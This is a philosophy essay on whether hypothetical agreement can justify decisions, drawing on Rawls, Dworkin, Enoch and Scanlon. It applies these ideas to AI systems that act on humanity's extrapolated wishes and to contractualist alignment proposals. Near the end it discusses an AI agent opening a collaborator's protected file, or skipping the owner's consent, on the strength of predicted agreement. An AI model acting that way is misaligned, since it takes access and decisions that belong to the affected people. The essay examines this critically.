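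If zealots react in this way, offering them other votes in return for the ban could make them less willing to sign. They might be more willing if the ban required each side to renounce a claim it holds sacred, since neither side would then be trading its claim for votes. But tolerant people have no such claim to renounce, so they would have little to offer except the votes that zealots find offensive.

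Someone who refuses one kind of offer may still accept another. Even Cederborg's fanatics would give up a small chance of inflicting the greatest punishment on heretics for a large chance of inflicting a lesser one. But nobody can offer them a lesser punishment in return for a ban on punishing heretics, because the ban would forbid that too.

### Religious toleration

The longest record of rivals agreeing not to control each other comes from religion. The philosopher John Rawls used Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe to show how a truce differs from a shared conviction. Both churches believed that rulers had a duty to uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. They accepted toleration only because neither could win without unacceptable losses, and Rawls thought that either would have abandoned it once it became strong enough. In terms of the earlier test, c and L stayed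 the same, and the agreement lasted only while q was high.

France fits this description fairly well. In 1598, after decades of civil war, Henry IV granted the Protestant minority limited rights of worship and let it keep fortified towns. The crown took the fortresses away in the 1620s, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the remaining rights. The test predicts this order, since the Catholic majority had little to fear once the Protestants were disarmed. But more than fifty years passed between the disarmament and the revocation, so the balance of power can't be the whole explanation.

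In 1555 the Catholic and Lutheran princes of the Holy Roman Empire agreed at Augsburg to stop fighting over religion. Each prince could choose either faith for his own territory, and subjects who disagreed could leave. The princes gave up control over each other but kept it over nearly everyone else. Negotiators can be expected to protect themselves, so a ban they design on controlling others will protect outsiders only if one of the negotiators represents them.

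Rawls thought that people who first accept toleration as a truce may come to value it for its own sake if they live under it for long enough. Most believers don't have a fully worked-out theory of how their faith bears on politics, so they can adjust their views without abandoning the faith. The best example is the Catholic Church, which declared at the Second Vatican Council in 1965 that everyone has a right to religious freedom because of the dignity of the human person. The declaration applied even in countries where Catholics had no rival to fear, so a truce alone would not explain it.

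This is good evidence that a desire to control others can fade, but it took the Church about four centuries, and many truces have collapsed. Delegates who meet once would have to start from the convictions they already hold. Sen (1996) suggests in *Rights* that thinking about the liberal paradox can affect how people form their preferences when their lives are interdependent. Delegates for people's extrapolated wishes might go through some of that change before they negotiated, though we can't predict how many would become tolerant.

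### Which kinds of control the parties would give up

Negotiators could consider each kind of control separately instead of accepting or rejecting a ban on all of them. Equal rivals would agree to ban a kind of control if L were greater than c for both sides. They would almost certainly ban torture for heresy, because few people want to inflict it as much as they want to avoid it. They might not ban an alcohol tax. If a party gains 2 from taxing other people's drink and loses only 1 from paying the tax itself, it would rather risk being taxed than give up the chance to tax others. The likeliest agreement between evenly matched parties is therefore a short list of the worst things they could do to each other, which would exclude much less than Cederborg's rule or Dworkin's.

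The parties would also have to agree on what counts as control. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker who share a public space with no rule about smoking. Each can describe the other's wish as an attempt to control them. A ban on controlling desires doesn't settle which of them is right, so they would have to agree on who has the right to what before either could tell what they would give up under the ban. Reaching that agreement could be as hard as the negotiation the ban was meant to simplify.

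Parties that are equal today can still fail to agree if one expects to grow. Suppose an ordinary party has half the seats but expects to have 80% in a generation. It would then expect 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.8 without a ban, so it does better to wait than to sign a permanent one. If it could break the agreement later, it might sign now and do so once it was stronger, as stronger churches sometimes did. Unbreakable contracts, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could make possible, would prevent this but would also make a growing party more reluctant to sign.

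Cederborg's fanatics are the least likely to agree, because for them c is enormous and q is close to 0. If the ban required everyone's consent, the fanatics could block it or demand major concessions. The other parties could adopt the ban without them, and might all have good reasons to, but they would then be imposing it on the fanatics.

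## Whether hypothetical agreement can justify a decision

If the other parties ban controlling desires without including the fanatics, they can't claim that the fanatics agreed to the ban. They might instead claim that the fanatics would have agreed under fairer conditions, for instance if they hadn't known which side they would be on. This is a *hypothetical agreement*, one that people didn't make but supposedly would make under stated conditions. Proposals for a parliament of people also rely on hypothetical agreement, since a philosopher or an AI works out what imaginary delegates would accept and real people have to live with the result.

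The best-known modern example is John Rawls's original position. Its parties choose principles of justice for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions, so they can't bargain for rules that favour themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* notes that Hume, Smith and Kant had described the impartial point of view as one person's judgment, whereas Rawls described it as an agreement among representatives of everyone. He argued that the parties would choose the largest political liberty compatible with the same liberty for all, and would allow only inequalities that benefit the worst off.

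### A contract that nobody signed

In his 1973 essay *The Original Position*, Dworkin granted that the parties would choose Rawls's principles and asked why that should matter to anyone else. An actual contract is itself a reason to hold people to its terms. If you sign a bad deal because you misjudged your interests, the other side can still fairly hold you to it. A hypothetical contract has no such force because, in Dworkin's words, it "is no contract at all".

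He imagines two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player could say that the other would have agreed to a rule requiring this if asked before the game. But that only draws attention to how fair and sensible the rule is. If the second player could show that the rule was unfair, his hypothetical agreement would do nothing to justify it.

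It also matters when a person would have agreed. Suppose that on Monday you would have sold a painting for $100, and on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. No court should make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin thinks Rawls's argument has this form, because it holds people who know their talents to a choice they would have made in ignorance. The imaginary bets on the size of the universe have the same form, because they hold people to deals that made sense only before they learned the facts.

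Rawls's defenders can say that the parties' ignorance of their talents only stops them from demanding unfair advantages. Dworkin replies that if a principle is obviously unfair, we can reject it without imagining an agreement. If it isn't obviously unfair, hiding people's talents from them also changes which principles are in their interest, so their choice shows little about the interests of people who know their talents.

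One of Dworkin's variations is more damaging to bargaining theories than to Rawls. In it, the second player would have accepted the rule, but only because he badly wanted to play and the first player insisted on it. He can reply that he is lucky nobody raised the matter before the game. People can exploit a rival's weakness like this in a bargain, but not in Rawls's original position. In the earlier example, Nash's rule gave a fanatical 1% of people 3% of the future because everyone else feared the hell the fanatics wanted. The others would have given in under pressure, but that is a poor reason to hand over the resources when nobody has pressured them.

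### Reasons that people already have

Rawls said that an imaginary agreement should interest us because we already accept its conditions, or could come to accept them after philosophical reflection. On this view, the original position is a way of working out what our own ideas about fairness imply. T. M. Scanlon uses agreement similarly in his moral theory, according to which an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement.

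Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that Dworkin's objection doesn't apply to theories like Scanlon's. Nobody thinks you must refrain from hurting people only because you promised to. Most moral duties don't come from actual consent, so a theory of those duties isn't defective just because hypothetical consent doesn't bind people as a promise would.

Politics is a harder case because governments force people to obey. Stark gives the example of someone who weeds your garden without asking and then demands $25 on the grounds that you would have agreed to pay it. You owe nothing, and the gardener has no right to take the money. Stark concludes that hypothetical consent can show that political principles are justified, but that a state needs a further argument before it may enforce them. Rawls has such an argument, because he thinks everyone has a natural duty to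 support just institutions. Stark admits that this doesn't make obedience voluntary, just as a patient who has every reason to have an operation hasn't chosen it if surgeons operate against her will.

This defence is weaker for an AI that acts on humanity's combined wishes than for a moral theory, because the AI would impose its decisions on everyone from the start. Proving that everyone would agree to those decisions wouldn't settle whether anyone may build a machine to carry them out. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Stark quotes, offers a partial answer. He argues that because people can't opt out of living under a state, the nearest substitute for a free choice is showing that each person has good enough reason to accept it. People couldn't opt out of a world run by a superintelligent AI either. But the AI's builders could ask people before turning it on, whereas children are born under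 governments that already exist.

### Consent that nobody can ask for

Dworkin accepted one use of hypothetical consent. A doctor may give a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who would have agreed to it, because the patient's will was inclined that way when the doctor had to act. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks why hypothetical consent permits the transfusion and how far the permission extends.

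Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would have refused treatment, a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds and a man who is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, even if survival would be equally good for both. Her refusal is part of who she takes herself to be, while he may want to be rid of his fear. Doctors should therefore care about the commitments that patients identify with, a concern Enoch calls *nonalienation*. Asking what someone would have consented to is often a good way to respect those commitments.

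Consent also protects *sovereignty*, which is having the final say over something. Enoch describes a daughter who won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but if he insists, the decision is his, even if he would have chosen differently after more thought. Hypothetical consent can partly serve nonalienation, but it can't replace sovereignty, which is why it can never make sex permissible after a refusal. Enoch thinks political authority depends heavily on sovereignty. Even a dictator who ruled in line with everyone's deepest commitments would deny them the final say.

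This distinction gives limited support to extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, and an AI that gives him box B serves his existing wish for the diamond. If the AI instead acts on what Fred would want after fifty years of growth, he may not recognise the wish as his own. In Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would see their idealised self as an unwelcome and alien creature. In their example, you are buying a birthday present for your partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, you might no longer be able to justify favouring your partner over strangers, but you might not want to follow that conclusion now. If so, acting on your idealised wishes would not secure nonalienation or sovereignty.

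### Whether the agreement adds anything

Dworkin's poker example suggests a more general objection, that hypothetical agreement is redundant. Suppose the transfusion is permissible because the patient would have agreed to it. She would have agreed because she wants to live. If A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C. The transfusion is therefore permissible because she wants to live, and her hypothetical agreement seems to add nothing to the justification.

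Enoch accepts this reasoning except for its last step. A substance is soluble in water because of its physical structure, and substances with different structures can be soluble. If a biological process would work with any soluble substance, solubility explains it better than the particular substance's structure does. Similarly, one patient might agree to a transfusion because she fears death, another out of duty to her family, and a third because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat all three, the treatment is permissible because each would have agreed, whatever her reason.

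Enoch notes that this reply works less well when the claim is that the person would have agreed if they were rational. We can't work out what a rational person would accept without asking what there is good reason to accept. Anyone who says the fanatics would accept a ban on controlling desires if they were reasonable must already think the ban is reasonable. They might as well argue for that directly, so the redundancy objection succeeds against claims of this kind.

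Bargains between rival views seem different at first because the parties have conflicting reasons. The two donors' gifts to a fertility charity and a contraception charity would cancel out, which scores 0 on each donor's scale, while bed nets score 6. Neither donor's moral view ranks bed nets first, so their agreement seems to be the reason for choosing them. But a critic can answer that bed nets are better than cancelled gifts by both donors' standards, and that this is a good reason to fund them whether or not the donors would agree to.

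Suppose a fourth charity treats painful infections that can also cause infertility. It scores 8 for the utilitarian and 3 for the anti-natalist. Both donors would rather fund it than cancel each other out, but the utilitarian prefers it to bed nets and the anti-natalist doesn't. If they actually agree to fund either charity, that agreement settles the matter, and neither can fairly back out on the grounds that the other deal would have suited them better. Dworkin attributes this independent force to actual contracts.

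A hypothetical agreement can't settle the choice by itself. Nash's rule selects bed nets because the product of the two parties' gains is higher for bed nets (6 × 6 = 36) than for the alternative (8 × 3 = 24), but the case for bed nets then depends on the conditions behind the rule, which someone has to defend on their merits. The imagined agreement is therefore redundant when one deal is clearly better for everyone, and when several deals would be acceptable, there may be no fact about which one the parties would have made.

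A hypothetical bargain can still help justify a decision to someone who thinks it important in itself that every side could accept the decision. The utilitarian might accept bed nets because survivors go on to have happy lives, and the anti-natalist because fewer parents lose a child. As with the three patients, their reasons can differ as long as each side would accept the decision. But this requirement only excludes options that some side couldn't accept, so it doesn't settle the choice between the last two charities, either of which both donors could accept.

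### What the parties would have agreed to

The two donors are real people, so facts about them bear on which deal they would make. One may be more patient or a better negotiator, and each has money to spend if the talks fail. Two theories in Jane's mind have no patience or negotiating skill. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this, describing the task as selecting a disagreement point that makes bargaining theory give satisfactory results. That is a sensible way to design a decision rule, but it means that we judge the imagined bargain by whether we like its verdicts, so the bargain can't justify them.

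They also mention that maximising the sum of the parties' scores can count as a solution to a bargaining problem. Applied to moral theories, this is the same as maximising expected choiceworthiness, the main rival to bargaining. Someone told to do whatever the parties would agree to therefore can't tell from that instruction which of the two methods to use.

The number of seats and the agenda also affect what the delegates would agree to, as Kira's choice of dinner showed. A parliament of people has the same gaps, because its delegates are models that somebody has to build. The builders decide how stubborn the delegates are, what they believe about the voting rule and when they stop negotiating.

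One response is to trust only results that hold under every reasonable choice of settings. If Jane is choosing among only the original three charities, Nash's rule selects bed nets whether the disagreement point is doing nothing, a coin toss between the other two charities or the worst outcome for each theory, so she doesn't have to decide which is right. This helps much less with the fanatics, whose share of the future could be anything from 1% to all of it, depending on the disagreement point and how terrible their hell is.

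Idealising people's wishes requires further choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone has to decide how to resolve contradictions in a person's preferences, and whether consistency matters much at all. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give first intuitions compared with simple and general principles, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far reflection may move people from their original views.

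These questions would have answers if there were one correct way to idealise people's wishes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the idea of a correct way is hard to reconcile with the usual motive for basing morality on people's wishes, which is doubt that objective moral facts exist. Someone who shares that doubt has no obvious reason to follow an objectively correct procedure rather than the one they prefer. But if each person reflects in the way they prefer, people may well reach different conclusions.

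Even extensive agreement may not be enough. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would support many of the same policies with today's technology, such as curing diseases. But if they had enough power to fill galaxies with one precise kind of experience, each might think the other's choice would waste nearly all of that power.

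Extrapolation can still be useful. If Fred wants a diamond and doesn't know which box it is in, every plausible way of idealising his wishes gives the same answer. The choices about how to idealise matter more as the AI moves further from what people want now. If its builders make those choices, they can't say the result is simply what humanity would have wanted.

### A parliament of one person's possible selves

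Idealisation raises problems even with one person. Many philosophers have held that what is good for you is what you would want if you were fully informed, or what a fully informed version of you would advise. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable.

Sobel's first objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so they have many possible advisers, who may disagree. Others concern how an adviser could compare two lives. To know what each is like, the adviser would apparently have to live both, but the first would affect how they experienced the second. Erasing their memory in between would remove this effect but make the lives hard to compare. Finally, an adviser used to a nearly perfect existence might think an ordinary person would be better off dead.

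*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers whether these objections threaten a version of coherent extrapolated volition for one person. It answers the first objection with a moral parliament. An AI would extrapolate the person from several points in their life and along different paths of development, then let some of the resulting selves vote and trade with one another.

In the comments on that essay, Yudkowsky responds to the other objections. He doubts that the best judge of a life is always someone who has lived it, because living as a heroin addict would give him an overwhelming desire for heroin without giving him a good reason to take it. An AI could instead predict what each life would be like and judge the predictions by the person's present values. The person would then have nothing to forget, and the order of the lives wouldn't matter. He suggests that the last objection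 arises because people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, so an adviser would see ordinary life as a terrible loss. An AI would have to correct for this anyway, since such reactions make people's choices inconsistent. Another commenter adds that the obvious advice would be to raise the person to the adviser's level.

These replies are fairly convincing when the adviser differs from us in ways we can describe. The parliament's answer to the first objection is less complete. Suppose an AI extrapolates what Maya would want after reflection, starting from her at 20 and at 40. From age 20 it follows six paths of reflection, and all six resulting selves want her to devote her life to music. From age 40 it follows two, and both selves put her family first. If each self gets one seat, music has 75% of the seats, but if each starting age gets half the seats, music has 50%. Advanced AI might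 run billions of these reflections for each person, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, but adding more selves wouldn't settle how to weigh them.

One commenter asks why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when people don't regard it as finally settling conflicts between people. A partial answer is that Maya's selves aren't separate people with separate lives to lose. She might come to care about both music and family, and she will live with the compromise herself. She can also say what she thinks of the result. If she rejects it after hearing the reasons, an AI that went ahead anyway would be overriding her refusal on the basis of a vote that never took place.

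### Why it matters who is bargaining

Dworkin's objection doesn't apply when the parties are moral theories, because Jane doesn't owe utilitarianism anything and can't wrong it by holding it to a deal it never made. She can use the bargain to make decisions if it handles her doubts better than the alternatives. Enoch compares a limited use of hypothetical consent to asking what Jesus would do, since the answer can be good evidence about what is right without being what makes it right.

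The redundancy objection is also harmless here, because Jane can admit that her decision rests on the formula or voting rule and that the delegates only help her to picture it. Indeterminacy remains a practical problem, which Jane can reduce by choosing the disagreement point and agenda before she knows which charity they favour. But she doesn't have to justify her choice to anyone if another would have been just as reasonable.

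People can object both that they never agreed and that their delegates accepted bad terms. Misleading the delegates about a lottery is harmless when they represent theories, but it matters when they represent people, because even an actual contract isn't binding if one side obtained it by deception. In Cederborg's example, the people whose delegates accept a terrible punishment would have a strong complaint even if they had sent those delegates themselves.

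Designers can't get the consent of billions of people, some of them infants, which is a reason to stop claiming that everyone consented. They could instead claim to have reasons that everyone should be able to accept. Political philosophers call this idea *public justification*, the principle that a state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people.

Barrett and Schmidt, in a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, ask whether people's own moral doubts give them a reason to support this principle. Reasonable people reach different moral conclusions because their evidence and experiences differ and the arguments are hard, which should also make each of them less certain. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that moral uncertainty supports a strong commitment to public justification in designing institutions, but not a rule without exceptions. The commitment can give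 way when the moral stakes are high.

Their argument has the advantage of requiring less agreement at the start. Critics complain that other defences of public justification rest on disputed moral claims, sometimes hidden in the definition of who counts as reasonable. Barrett and Schmidt allow for uncertainty about those claims too. But their exception for high stakes is hard to apply to choosing the goals of a superintelligent AI, because the stakes are so high that people who were sure of their own values could always use it to avoid justifying themselves. Also, an uncertain person can reject a theory by giving it almost no credence, whereas someone whom a government finds unreasonable still has to live under its laws.

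### Predicting agreement instead of asking

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems act on predictions of what the affected people would agree to. The ideal is a fully informed negotiation in which everyone benefits and nobody deceives, manipulates or coerces anyone. Because such negotiations take a lot of resources, an AI would usually approximate them. It might simulate a bargain, estimate what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule that has worked in similar cases.

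Levine and colleagues suggest measuring a decision's benefit by Nash's product of gains. The AI would choose the method with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the resources the method uses. It would therefore follow a rule in routine cases and simulate a bargain when the situation is unusual or the stakes are high.

They tested part of this with four language models and 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In half the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the other half, it would only slightly benefit the rule-breaker. Models told to apply rules did well on the second kind of case and badly on the first. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Models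 told to choose a method for each case fell in between.

The researchers wrote the test's correct answers themselves, and in the hard cases they based those answers on what a simulated bargain would recommend. The test therefore shows that models can carry out the reasoning when told to. It doesn't show that the people affected would agree, because nobody asked them. Predictions from bargaining theory can be wrong about this, as Malter and Metcalfe found when they asked people to judge the outcomes of Nash's theory.

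Opening the file is like treating the unconscious patient, since the owner can't answer but would probably say yes. The comparison would fail if the agent could reach the owner. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Taking the book without asking would be wrong even if you correctly predicted that the colleague would say yes.

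Levine and colleagues' proposal has trouble with this because it treats asking as a way to get information. Suppose going ahead is worth 100 if the owner would agree and −100 if not, and the AI is 95% sure the owner would agree. Without asking, it expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. If it asks, it goes ahead only after a yes and expects 95, minus any value lost by asking. So it will skip the question whenever that loss is more than 5. An AI could give extra weight to having asked, but someone would first have to decide how much sovereignty is worth.

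Levine and colleagues think actual bargaining is especially important in new situations where several parties need a definite settlement, and they point to legislatures and citizens' assemblies. They also describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party to which all the affected neighbours have agreed. An AI that knew about their agreement could justify an exception to the ban. This case is much stronger than the file, because the neighbours actually consented.

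*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) also has AI systems simulate agreement when people can't negotiate, but the simulation is an exchange of reasons, following Scanlon. An objection counts only if it is personal, belongs to an individual rather than a group, and is general enough for others in the same position to share. These conditions would probably exclude a fanatic's wish to see heretics suffer, because the wish isn't a complaint about how a rule treats the fanatic. They also give less influence to people who would refuse to agree until they got more. But the more the result depends on which objections are reasonable, the less the imagined agreement adds to the reasons themselves.

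Predictions could also serve as proposals for real people to consider. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI debaters could represent the different parties and work out a deal, which a human committee would then accept or reject. The debaters might find compromises that people would miss, and the committee's decision would be actual rather than hypothetical. Actual decisions can be flawed too, since people may be misinformed or may accept bad terms because they can't wait for better ones. And unless the other people affected have authorised the committee, its members can consent only for themselves.
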